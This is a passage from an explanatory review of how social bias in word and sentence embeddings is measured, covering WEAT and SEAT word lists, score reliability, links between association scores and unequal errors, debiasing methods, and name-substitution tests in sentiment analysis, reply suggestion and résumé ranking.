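Some lists contain the association they are supposed to test. A list for domestic work included "mom", which guarantees a link with women. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", so it would make older people look uglier by definition. Lists can also fail to represent the groups. One pair, from American census data, was supposed to contrast Black and White surnames, but "Harris" and "Robinson" appeared on both lists. The two lists were almost indistinguishable in the embedding, with a separation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.93 for career and family words.

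To see how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno imagined a researcher asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They trained embeddings on both kinds of review and compared six published lists of female words with the average vector of the unpleasant words. Some lists showed no significant difference between the genres, while others showed a large one. The six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for the history and biography reviews.

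A permutation test doesn't detect this problem, because it only regroups the chosen words and never tries other words for the same concept.

### How repeatable are the scores?

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested whether gender scores stay the same when irrelevant details change. On each of three text collections, they trained 32 embeddings with word2vec and 32 with GloVe, changing only the random starting point within each set of 32. They scored words against 23 gender pairs, such as "father" and "mother".

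Most words got similar scores from one training run to the next. Scores for rare words were less stable, and the share of words with unreliable scores was about ten times as high in the full vocabulary as among the 10,000 most frequent words. The random starting point of training is therefore unlikely to explain large differences between embeddings, at least for common words.

Words within the same list also mostly gave similar results, but this depended on the text. The eight mathematics words gave consistent results in posts from a science forum but not in posts from a history forum. The family words were more consistent. This may help explain why the result of the career and family test holds under so many changes of method, while the result of the mathematics test often does not.

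Agreement between scoring formulas was worse. Du and colleagues compared the difference in cosines with RIPA and with a score based on a word's 100 nearest neighbours, and concluded that the three do not agree. Agreement was low both for single words scored against all the gender pairs and for single gender pairs applied to all the words. However, the formulas' scores for words correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92, so the formulas broadly agree on which words lean more male or more female. A rough ordering of occupations is therefore safer to rely on than an exact score for one word, such as "nurse".

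The training algorithm accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in how well the formulas agreed, and the choice of text for only 3 per cent. Du and colleagues did not test regional names, age or sentence encoders. Their results concern only consistency, which does not show that a measure captures what it is meant to.

### Millions of pairs from a few thousand people

*Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (October 2026), by Ekta Yadav of the recruitment company Randstad, audits six multilingual sentence encoders. Yadav tested them on 99,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions, with each biography labelled male or female. For each profession, she computed the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a low average as a sign of gender bias.

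The first version of the analysis compared two models on all the pairs at once and gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference in average cosine of only 0.0046. It wrongly treated the pairs as independent. A thousand men and a thousand women form a million pairs, but these come from only 2,000 biographies, so one unusual biography affects a thousand pairs. Treating repeated names in SEAT's templates as independent is a similar mistake.

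Yadav replaced this with a test that has one observation per profession:

1. Compute the average cosine for each profession in both models and subtract one model's average from the other's.
2. Rank the 28 differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones. If the models don't differ, the two sums should be similar.
4. Calculate how often random signs would produce sums at least as unequal. This gives the p-value.

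This is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For confidence intervals, Yadav resampled individual biographies instead of pairs.

The audit used the corrected test to compare two ways of training the encoder E5 further: binary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to judge whether two documents match, and knowledge distillation, which teaches it to reproduce another model's outputs. The average cosine was 0.776 in the original E5-Base, 0.764 after binary fine-tuning (p = 0.218) and 0.599 after distillation (p = 7.45 × 10^-9). The p-value for distillation is the lowest possible with 28 professions, 2/2^28, which means that the average fell for every profession.

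Yadav concludes that distillation increases measured bias, but the low p-value shows only that the cosines fell consistently. If distillation spread all biographies further apart, the average cosine between men's and women's biographies would fall in every profession without any change in how the model treats gender. Comparing that average with the averages among men's biographies and among women's would have helped to rule out this explanation.

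Some evidence suggests that something like this happened. When Yadav subtracted the overall average vector from every embedding, or removed the directions with the most variation, the effect of distillation became unstable and sometimes reversed. The teacher for E5-Base was the original E5-Base, so copying it probably taught the model little new about gender.

The audit relies partly on StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotyped and anti-stereotyped alternatives. The score is the difference between the two alternatives' cosine similarities to a context sentence. An asterisk marks significance at the 0.05 level.

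| Model | Profession | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.0018 | 0.0094* | -0.0017 | 0.0043 |
| After binary fine-tuning | -0.0002 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 | -0.0199 |
| After distillation | 0.0129* | -0.0004 | 0.0132* | -0.0019 |

Distillation raised the scores for profession and gender, but the score for race fell from a significant 0.0094 to about zero. Binary fine-tuning scores slightly higher than distillation on gender, although only distillation's score is significant. The tests compare each score with zero, not the models with each other, and Yadav did not correct for running 24 of them. The evidence that distillation is worse than binary fine-tuning is therefore weak, even with the corrected statistics.

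### Which faults can researchers repair?

The counting errors are the easiest to fix. In SEAT, a researcher can keep the eight sentences about Katie together and shuffle names instead of sentences. Adding templates would then make each name's average more precise, but getting more evidence about a group would require more names.

Researchers can also correct for crowding without access to a model's internal workings. With a commercial encoder, for example, they can embed a large sample of ordinary texts, compute the average and covariance of the vectors, and report the scores with and without whitening. To reduce the risk that one odd word list determines the result, they can run several lists per concept, match them for word frequency, and publish the range of scores along with each list's average cosines. Even so, no collection of lists can cover everything that "pleasant" might mean.

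Retraining from another random start, or on shuffled text, is harder, because only the developer of a commercial encoder can do it.

Better statistics can't make up for the lack of a correct score to compare with. No independent figure shows how strongly a model should associate the names Emily and Lakisha with pleasant words. BERT's score on test 3 is 0.55 before whitening and -0.30 after it, and a researcher can prefer one only by relying on evidence from other words.

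## Whether the score predicts unfair behaviour: correlation and intervention studies

Even without a correct score for comparison, researchers can check association scores against the errors of systems that use the embeddings. If the scores predict fairness, embeddings with higher scores should lead to more unequal errors, and lowering a score should make the errors more equal. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that had used WEAT or SEAT, but they knew of no earlier research that had confirmed this relationship.

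### Raising and lowering WEAT on purpose

One embedding gives only one pair of numbers, a WEAT score and an error gap. To get enough pairs for a correlation, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made many versions of each embedding, some more stereotyped than the original and some less.

1. They trained an embedding with word2vec or fastText and measured its WEAT effect size.
2. They altered the embedding to strengthen or weaken its stereotypes and measured WEAT again.
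3. They trained the same application on each version, keeping the vectors fixed.
4. They measured how much the application's error rates differed between groups and compared this gap with the WEAT score.

Two methods altered the embeddings. Dataset balancing deletes sentences before training. Deleting some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, while deleting some like "She was a talented analyst" strengthens it. At most 5 per cent of the text was removed. Attract-Repel changes the vectors after training. It moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst" to weaken the stereotype, or does the opposite to strengthen it.

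One application was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, which pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with versions that use the other pronoun. A biased system makes more mistakes when the physician is "she". The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers compared English tweets about men with English tweets about women, and in Spanish they looked separately at hate speech against women and against migrants.

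The researchers measured gaps in precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and in recall, the share of hateful tweets that the system flags. Low recall for tweets about women means more abuse stays online, and low precision means more harmless posts are removed.

| Task | Relationship between WEAT and the error gap |
|---|---|
| Coreference, English, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec for precision and recall; none with fastText |
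| Hate speech, English, gender | None overall; for recall, positive with Attract-Repel and negative with dataset balancing |
| Hate speech, Spanish, gender | Never positive; moderate and negative for precision with fastText |
| Hate speech, Spanish, migrants | None overall; positive for recall only with fastText and dataset balancing; negative for precision with word2vec |

The recall results for English hate speech are a particular problem for anyone using WEAT to track progress, because two methods can lower the score equally while moving the error gap in opposite directions. Even before any alteration, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

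Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT scores do not correlate reliably with unfair behaviour across tasks and languages. They still consider WEAT a good way to describe human texts, but advise against using it to measure bias in models or to judge whether debiasing has worked.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because they come from fewer embeddings. The researchers also had to write new word lists, since the existing translation used almost entirely grammatically feminine nouns for both science and art. For the migrant test, they contrasted names such as Yeison and Britney with names such as Agustina and Joaquín. They took the names from a study that ranked them by social class, so the test may measure attitudes to class as much as to migration.

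The English experiments used no first names because WinoBias contains none. The researchers replaced the names in the career test with words like "he" and "sister". They also did not test age.

### Matching the words to the task

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the earlier study had often compared two different biases. A WEAT score for mathematics and poetry concerns school subjects, while WinoBias concerns jobs. A weak correlation might only mean that an embedding can be stereotyped about one but not the other.

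They therefore took the words for WEAT from the test data. For WinoBias these were its job titles, with "he", "him", "she" and "her" as attributes. For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful tweets, using the score

log₂ [ P(word | hateful tweet) / P(word) ]

The study scored each word by dividing its share of the words in hateful tweets by its share overall and taking the base-2 logarithm, so a word with shares of 0.4 per cent and 0.1 per cent scores log₂ 4 = 2. It kept words that appeared in at least ten tweets, took the 40 with the highest scores, and chose the final list by hand. It selected harmless words and words typical of each group in a similar way.

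They also added a comparison by race, using a statistical model of dialect to separate tweets in language typical of white Americans from tweets in language typical of African Americans. For each setting they made 45 versions of the embedding, more than twice as many as the earlier study. The table shows the range of rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1 (a combination of the two), across word2vec and fastText.

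| Task | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | -0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | -0.14 to 0.33 | -0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | -0.23 to 0.24 | -0.17 to 0.08 |

The correlation for coreference is very high with matched words but disappears with the standard lists. A developer who ran the usual career or science test would therefore have learned nothing about how the coreference system treats a female physician.

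However, the comparison changes more than the test words. For the matched test, Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings by strengthening or weakening the links between job titles and pronouns. For the standard lists, they altered the links between gendered words and careers, mathematics or art. In the matched case, the same alteration changes both the WEAT score and the coreference errors. This is good evidence that the coreference system relies on those links, but it doesn't show that WEAT could rank unaltered embeddings.

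Matching the words barely helped for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hateful, while a coreference system links a pronoun to a job title, much as WEAT does. There may still be a weak relationship. If African American words move closer to hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets by African Americans, lowering precision and raising recall for that group. The gender test implies a similar pattern. With matched words, all eight correlations for precision and recall have the expected sign, though only one is significant (0.33, p = 0.021).

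Even for coreference, a WEAT score of zero doesn't reliably mean that a system is fair. At that score, the system's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. For this reason, Katô and Miyao advise against replacing the WinoBias test with WEAT.

### Why biased associations and unequal errors can be independent

There is also a theoretical reason to expect weak correlations. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) defines fairness as equal performance for different groups of users, and argues that it can be completely unrelated to association bias. Its thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south, and in the simplest version each text is a single word.

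1. Every group uses the same general words for negative, positive and neutral feelings, each in a quarter of its texts. In the remaining quarter, it uses another region's name as an insult. Northerners write "eastern", easterners "western", westerners "southern" and southerners "northern".
2. A classifier trained on these texts learns that all four regional words are negative. It has a biased association for every group, but it labels everyone's texts correctly, so performance is equal.
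3. A developer removes the association between "northern" and negative feelings in order to help northerners.
4. The classifier no longer recognises "northern" as an insult. Southerners are the ones who write it, so accuracy on their texts can fall from 100 to 75 per cent. Northerners never write it and gain nothing.

Removing the association would help northerners only if they used the word more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues argue that this condition, which they call the In-Group Affinity Assumption, is mostly false. One study they cite found that the names of male pop stars were among the best signs that a user of Chinese social media was a young woman. Removing the male association from those names would mainly affect texts by young women. They accept an exception for slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed.

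The argument is sound for texts about other people, but not for résumés. Lakisha's résumé has "Lakisha" at the top, and few other applicants' résumés do, so the assumption holds for first names in hiring. The argument also covers people only as users. In the thought experiment, the insult targets northerners whether or not the classifier works well on their own texts.

Cabello and colleagues point out that the earlier coreference study doesn't measure fairness as they define it, because it compares sentences about women and men rather than sentences written by them. In their own experiment, they measured associations between gender and 60 occupations in 13 language models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used two variants of WEAT and Kurita and colleagues' word probabilities. To measure fairness, they had the models fill gaps in sentences and checked whether the answers agreed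 more often with men's choices than with women's.

They report that bias and fairness are uncorrelated, but publish only the signs of the correlations, so the sizes given here are calculated from the scores in their tables. For five of the six combinations of a bias measure (ignoring its direction) and a fairness measure, the correlation is between -0.15 and 0.19. The sixth is 0.61, between one variant of WEAT and a fairness measure that gives partial credit for lower-ranked answers. This would be significant on its own (p = 0.03), but with six combinations, a result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in seven. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about -0.4 to 0.7. The data therefore rule out a strong and consistent link, but not a moderate one.

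### Larger language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 language models, from small versions of BERT to GPT-Neo. For each measure, they calculated a score for every group, such as Asian, Black and White people. They used the variance of these scores as the model's overall bias, which is zero if the model treats all groups alike.

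One of their association measures was CEAT, which uses words in real sentences. They ran it first with the usual pleasant and unpleasant words, then with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from online comments. The table shows how changing the words affected CEAT's correlation with four measures of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms in detecting toxic comments | -0.12 → 0.04 | -0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
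| False alarms in detecting hate speech | -0.12 → 0.17 | -0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | -0.03 → -0.46 | 0.67 → -0.18 | -0.42 → 0.38 |

Matching the test words to the outcome being measured mostly helps here too. Using toxic words raises nearly all the correlations with toxicity, while for gender and race, pleasant and unpleasant words work better for sentiment. But many of the new correlations are not significant, and those for generated text come from only 12 models because the other seven were unsuitable for generating text.

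Measures of behaviour can also change with a model's settings. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random, the share of its sentences with negative sentiment rose from 4.6 to 15.6 per cent. They advise developers to choose a measure as close as possible to the final application.

Unreliable measures make any correlation look weaker than it is. In statistical terms,

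observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If an association test had a reliability of 0.3 and a measure of the error gap had a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect relationship between the underlying quantities would appear as a correlation of only 0.42. Sentence tests could well have low reliability. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) scored random subsets of professions in BERT with the templates "There is the ..." and "The ... is there". When they used vectors for the whole sentence, the scores from the two templates were slightly negatively correlated, even though the templates contain the same words.

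Delobelle and colleagues also compared association scores with a task that predicts people's professions from their biographies. They measured how much more often the system recognised a profession correctly for one gender than for the other. Most of the correlations were negative. They call this expected because the biography measure rises with bias, but WEAT scores rise with bias too, so a useful WEAT score should give a positive correlation. With only five models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.88 to be significant, so the negative sign may mean little. Their advice to test the application itself doesn't depend on this result, and they warn that companies could use association scores as proof that a model is unbiased.

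Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task, may be one reason association scores are only weakly linked to unfair behaviour. It changes the vectors, so an association detected beforehand may not survive. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing the bias of pre-trained models before fine-tuning them for two classification tasks did little to reduce discriminatory behaviour afterwards. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better, but simply changing how often words occurred together in those data did not help when the model had been pre-trained. Pre-training therefore still affects behaviour, even if an association score doesn't capture how.

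Some applications use a model without fine-tuning it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* contrasts the limited effect under fine-tuning with its findings for models adapted only through prompts. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity also uses the vectors unchanged. An association might affect its results more directly than those of a fine-tuned classifier, though the rest of each document also influences the cosine.

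None of these correlation studies covers the embedding models that companies now sell for search. The 2026 study of job advertisements by Kitahara and Yamaguchi includes both measures, but its association scores and job recommendations come from different models.

### Removing a gender direction

In debiasing studies, researchers deliberately lower a score and observe what happens. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023) groups the methods by whether they change the training data, the training procedure or the output of the finished model. The best-known method, hard debiasing, belongs to the last group. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) explain and test it in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial companies.

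Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced hard debiasing in 2016. It has three steps:

1. Subtract the vectors in pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he", and find the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the gender direction, g, with length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "doctor", by replacing its vector v with v − (v · g)g.
3. Adjust each gendered pair so that both words are equally far from all the neutral words.

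Suppose g is (1, 0), "he" is (1, 0) and "she" is (-1, 0). "Nurse" is (-0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" is (-0.8, 0.6) and "captain" is (0.6, -0.8). Setting the first entry of each job's vector to zero and scaling the vectors back to length 1 gives (0, 1) for "nurse" and "receptionist" and (0, -1) for "captain". All three now have a cosine of zero with both "he" and "she". But "nurse" and "receptionist" are now identical and "captain" points the opposite way, so a program can still tell the two female-dominated jobs from the male-dominated one. The example is extreme because it has only two dimensions, but the same thing happens in real embeddings if the remaining dimensions are related to gender.

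When the target words are neutral jobs and the attribute words are the adjusted pairs, WEAT can't detect any gender information that remains in the embeddings. Each job has the same average cosine with the male words as with the female words, so the gap between the target lists is zero by construction.

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg tested whether debiased word embeddings still contained gender information. Dwyer and colleagues report that the pair took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in an embedding and sorted their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original gender leaning for 92.5 per cent of the words, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A classifier trained to predict the leaning was right 88.8 per cent of the time after debiasing and 98 per cent before. For GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that confines gender to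 a few removable dimensions during training, a similar classifier was right 96.5 per cent of the time.

The gender information may come partly from names. Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, argue that gender bias in word embeddings comes mainly from stereotypical names rather than from words like "he" and "she". If so, a gender direction based on pronouns and family words would miss much of that bias.

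### Debiased sentence vectors

Sent-Debias, which Liang and colleagues published in 2020, extends hard debiasing to sentence encoders. It estimates the bias direction from real sentences that contain gendered words and removes that direction from the sentence vectors. Liang and colleagues relied mainly on SEAT to show that it worked. Yarrabelly and colleagues object that the SEAT results for Sent-Debias were not statistically significant and so can't establish that bias fell.

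To show that debiasing lowers the SEAT score, researchers would have to test the difference between the scores before and after debiasing, using the same words, as in comparisons between encoders. Even a clear reduction would have the same limitation as a reduction in WEAT, because debiasing removes the kind of difference that SEAT measures.

Debiasing BERT with Sent-Debias also lowered its scores, from 92.6 to 89.9 on judging the sentiment of film reviews, from 57.6 to 54.7 on judging grammar, and from 91.3 to 90.6 on matching questions with answers. Two of the three losses are nearly 3 points, although Yarrabelly and colleagues describe the drop as 1 to 2 per cent.

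Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, try to limit such losses by shrinking directions instead of deleting them. They collect the vectors of gendered words and calculate λ, the average squared length of these vectors along each principal direction. At their standard setting, the method multiplies a vector's component in that direction by

1 / (1 + λ)

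A direction with a λ of 9 keeps 10 per cent of its length, while one with a λ of 0.1 keeps 91 per cent. The paper reports better debiasing than most earlier methods, without a loss of performance on standard language tasks. SEAT can reveal bias but cannot show that a model has none, so the paper also tests coreference with WinoBias. It cites a 2022 review by Meade and colleagues that found many debiasing methods, including Sent-Debias, less effective than their creators had said. Some methods raised SEAT scores.

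### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot

Dwyer and colleagues applied hard debiasing to six embeddings, removing directions for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and social background one after another. GloVe, word2vec and spaCy have fixed word vectors, while BERT, GPT-2 and SBERT (a small sentence encoder) compute vectors for each input. The region pairs included contrasts such as northern and southern England. The ethnicity pairs included "immigrant" and "native", but not the European American and African American first names used in the standard tests.

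They then compared the original and debiased vectors with four measures.

The FCA team used WEAT to test ten stereotypes. In the original vectors, the link between social background and wealth was significant in every embedding except GPT-2. Debiasing reduced this link moderately and nearly eliminated a weaker one between ethnicity and financial risk in GloVe and word2vec. A link between age and responsibility weakened only slightly in word2vec and grew stronger in SBERT and GPT-2. The link between men and work was not significant in any embedding, although Caliskan and colleagues had found a very large effect in the same word2vec vectors. The FCA team suspects the results differ because it used words like "he" and "woman" instead of first names.

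**Direct bias** is a word's cosine with the bias direction. In GloVe, "colonel" was among the most male words and "ballerina" among the most female. Debiasing removes this direction, so it brought the average close to zero in most embeddings. The averages for BERT and GPT-2 stayed high, and some rose.

**Analogies.** The team had each embedding complete 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to ...", and judged whether each answer was biased, wrong or both. The table shows the numbers before and after debiasing.

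| Embedding | Biased answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 → 33 | 33 → 66 |
| word2vec | 19 → 30 | 22 → 51 |
| spaCy | 24 → 37 | 26 → 53 |
| SBERT | 4 → 29 | 4 → 35 |
| BERT | 16 → 41 | 53 → 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 → 27 | 88 → 90 |

For each embedding and characteristic, the team took the 5,000 words with the strongest leaning before debiasing and trained a classifier to predict that leaning from the debiased vectors of 1,000 of them. On the other 4,000, the classifier was more than 77 per cent accurate in every case and 92 per cent accurate for gender in GloVe, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

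Debiasing made the analogies worse in every embedding, though not necessarily by adding new prejudices, since the debiased vectors often gave the same word as the answer to many questions. GPT-2 gave "uncle" for every analogy about men and women, and spaCy gave "unemployed", which counts as a biased answer, for ten of the 15 about rich and poor people. The number of biased answers fell from 15 to 14 for gender but rose from 28 to 78 for disability. Removing six directions probably damaged the vectors more than removing one would have, but the team did not test the directions separately.

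The loss of quality matters most for SBERT, which of the six is the most similar to the encoders developers use for search. Its wrong answers rose from four to 35.

The classifier results also need a control, because the most biased words in BERT and GPT-2 often had nothing to do with the characteristic. In GPT-2, the words that leaned most strongly towards disability included "excavators" and "excited". Such a leaning is not a prejudice, and a classifier may recover it only because the dimensions of the embedding are related to each other, which is likely when vectors crowd into a few directions. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show what accuracy to expect without any social bias. For gender in GloVe, where the most biased words make sense, the 92 per cent accuracy is more convincing and agrees with Gonen and Goldberg.

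Dwyer and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures bias and that developers should examine each use separately. They did not build an application on the vectors, so the pilot can't show whether the remaining associations would harm customers. They suggest further research on this question.

### What a developer can conclude from a score

A score that remains high with other word lists is evidence that the embedding separates the tested words or names in a stereotyped way. If an application compares vectors directly, this difference is likely to affect its similarity scores. If a developer trains a classifier on the vectors, the association is a reason to test the classifier with those names. The score does not show how large the effect on people will be in either case, and it is not a sound basis for choosing one embedding over another.

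A low score shows only that one test did not detect one association between the chosen words. The system may still make unequal errors, as the coreference system did at a WEAT score of zero, and the same embedding may contain other stereotypes. A low score after debiasing is even weaker evidence if the debiasing removed the direction that the test measures.

WEAT scores are more informative when the test words come from the application, but finding such words makes the test much less convenient. To find matched words for hate speech, Katô and Miyao needed tweets labelled for both hatefulness and group. A developer who has such data can train the detector and count its errors for each group directly.

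## Measuring the outcome directly: sentiment, suggested replies and hiring

Even without data labelled by group, a developer can test a finished system by changing only a name or a gendered word in the input and comparing the outputs. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the same method on employers. Because the test measures behaviour directly, it doesn't rely on association scores, which correlate weakly with behaviour.

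### Film reviews with a reviewer's name

Packer and colleagues followed their table of WEAT scores with two demonstrations of this kind. In the first, they trained a linear classifier to judge whether a film review is positive, using the embeddings of only 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, as a developer with little data might. They then added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of each of the 100 shortest reviews in the test set. For five embeddings, they compared the average sentiment scores for European American and African American names, and for men's and women's names.

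The effect of the name varied between embeddings. Packer and colleagues also trained a control classifier on the same film reviews without any embedding. They concluded from its results that the sentiment attached to the names came from the embeddings and not from the reviews.

A classifier without an embedding typically learns a separate weight for each word, so a name that never occurs in the 2,000 reviews has no weight and can't change the score. A classifier with an embedding learns weights for the dimensions of the vectors. If words of praise have high values in some dimension, any name with a high value there also raises the score, even if that name never occurs in the reviews. The control therefore shows that the embedding carries sentiment over to the names, but not that WEAT would predict the size of the effect, because the difference between good and bad film reviews need not match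 the difference between words like "love" and "murder".

Using the shortest reviews probably makes the effect look larger than it would in reviews of typical length. If an encoder averages word vectors, one name contributes 5 per cent of the average for a 20-word text but only 0.5 per cent for a 200-word text.

Packer and colleagues consider the effect unimportant for someone choosing a film, but serious for a company that pays actors according to their average review scores. One remedy they suggest is replacing every name with the same placeholder word.

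Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) ran a similar test on 219 sentiment systems from a research competition, using 8,640 sentences designed to reveal differences by race and gender. Several systems consistently gave slightly higher scores to sentences about one race or gender.

### "Yes, she will" or "Yes, he will"

The second demonstration is a messaging app that suggests replies. It embeds the incoming message and each possible reply, and ranks the replies by their cosine with the message. For a question such as "Will the plumber be there today?", Packer and colleagues calculated

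bias = cos(question, "Yes, she will") − cos(question, "Yes, he will")

They did this for 200 occupations with the Universal Sentence Encoder, adding up the results of several question templates for each. "Waitress" leaned towards "she", which they considered harmless, but many of the other results worried them. A developer relying on USE-DAN's score of 0.02 for careers and family would not have expected these results.

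The calculation resembles an association test, but here the cosine also determines what the user sees. If the cosines for "plumber" are 0.61 with "she" and 0.62 with "he", the app puts "he" first, as it would if the gap were ten times as large. A constant tilt towards "he", which doesn't affect WEAT's d, would put the male reply first for most occupations. Adding up the biases across question templates can hide some of this. An occupation with a bias of 0.03 on one question and -0.01 on each of two others has a positive total, although the male reply comes first on two of the three questions.

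The app could avoid the problem by showing both replies. Packer and colleagues point out that this would look odd if the message already contained a pronoun, as in "Will she be there today?"

### Age in sentiment analysis

Neither demonstration tested age. Díaz, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, took 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers, such as "Old age is worth waiting for", and made a second version of each by replacing "old" with "young". They ran both versions through 15 sentiment tools and reported that the "young" sentences were 66 per cent more likely to be scored positive.

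The figure of 1.66 is the factor by which "young" multiplies the odds of a positive rather than a neutral score. Because the statistical model allows this effect to differ by type of tool, the figure applies only to tools that look up words in a list of sentiment scores and whose makers had not validated them on social media. For comparable tools that learn from labelled texts, the factor is 1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98, which is practically no effect. Taken individually, four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to score the "young" sentences as positive.

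Sentiment tools that look up words in a list don't need an embedding, so Díaz and colleagues ran a second experiment with ten versions of GloVe. They took 500 common adjectives, subtracted the vector for "young" from each, added the vector for "old", and found the nearest word. They also did the reverse. In one version of GloVe, "stubborn" became "obstinate" when shifted towards "old" and "courageous" when shifted towards "young". They put the new adjectives into simple sentences about a man, a woman or a person and ran the sentiment tools again. The odds of a positive rather than a neutral score were 0.91 times as high with the older adjectives as with a close synonym of the original, and 1.09 times as high with the younger ones. The effect is small, but it shows that the difference between "old" and "young" in GloVe carries some sentiment. No real application changes adjectives in this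 way, so the experiment is closer to an association test than to a test of behaviour.

Díaz and colleagues tried to remove the bias from a classifier trained on more than a million tweets. On average, it gave "young" sentences a 0.587 probability of being positive and "old" sentences 0.520. After they deleted the 13,781 training tweets that contained either word and retrained the classifier, the averages were 0.567 and 0.561. This is to be expected, because their classifier learned weights only for words it had seen. Deleting tweets would probably not work for a classifier built on an embedding, because the embedding would reintroduce the sentiment of "old", as it did with the names in the film reviews.

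### Résumés under different names

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, adapted the résumé experiment to embedding models.

1. They collected 554 public résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, including teachers, designers and chief executives.
2. They put a name at the top of each résumé. There were 20 first names for each of four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women), always with the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans.
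3. They embedded the texts with three open models built on the language model Mistral-7B, and ranked the résumés by their cosine with each job description.
4. They selected the top 10 per cent and used a chi-square test, which compares observed with expected counts, to check whether the groups were equally represented.

Three models and nine occupations give 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the percentage of tests in which each group had a significant advantage.

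| Comparison | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's, women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men, White women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White women, Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women, Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men, Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White, Black names of equal frequency | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
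| White, Black names; job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |
| Men's, women's names; job title only | 51.9% | 33.3% | 14.8% |

The percentages in the first row don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27, so they may be slightly off. The clearest result is that Black men's names never had an advantage over White men's names. Black women's names did better than Black men's in two-thirds of the tests, so adding a penalty for being Black to a penalty for being a woman would not predict these results.

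The 85.1 per cent figure is the share of tests that found a significant difference, whatever its size, not how often a White applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant. The smallest occupation had 20 résumés, which make 1,600 documents under 80 names. A tenth of that is 160, the minimum selection that Wilson and Caliskan report, so all the copies of a résumé competed with each other. A change in cosine too small to move an applicant past a different person could still sort the copies by name. The chi-square test also treats the copies as independent, the same mistake as in the first version of Yadav's audit. The experiment gives good evidence that the bias in these models has a consistent direction, but little evidence of how many real applicants would lose a place.

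### Rare names and short résumés

The direction of the bias depends on which White names the test uses. For the main results, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names in a large text collection, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they used White names about as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 14 of the 27 tests and White names in six.

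To find rare White names, Wilson and Caliskan had to replace names like John, Kevin and Sarah with names like Mildred, Ethel and Wilbert. Ethel and Wilbert are on the list of old people's names in the standard age test, so the second comparison may measure age as well as frequency. Rarity also doesn't explain all the main results. By the counts in the paper's appendix, the median Black woman's name is only about a quarter as frequent as the median Black man's, yet Black women did better than Black men.

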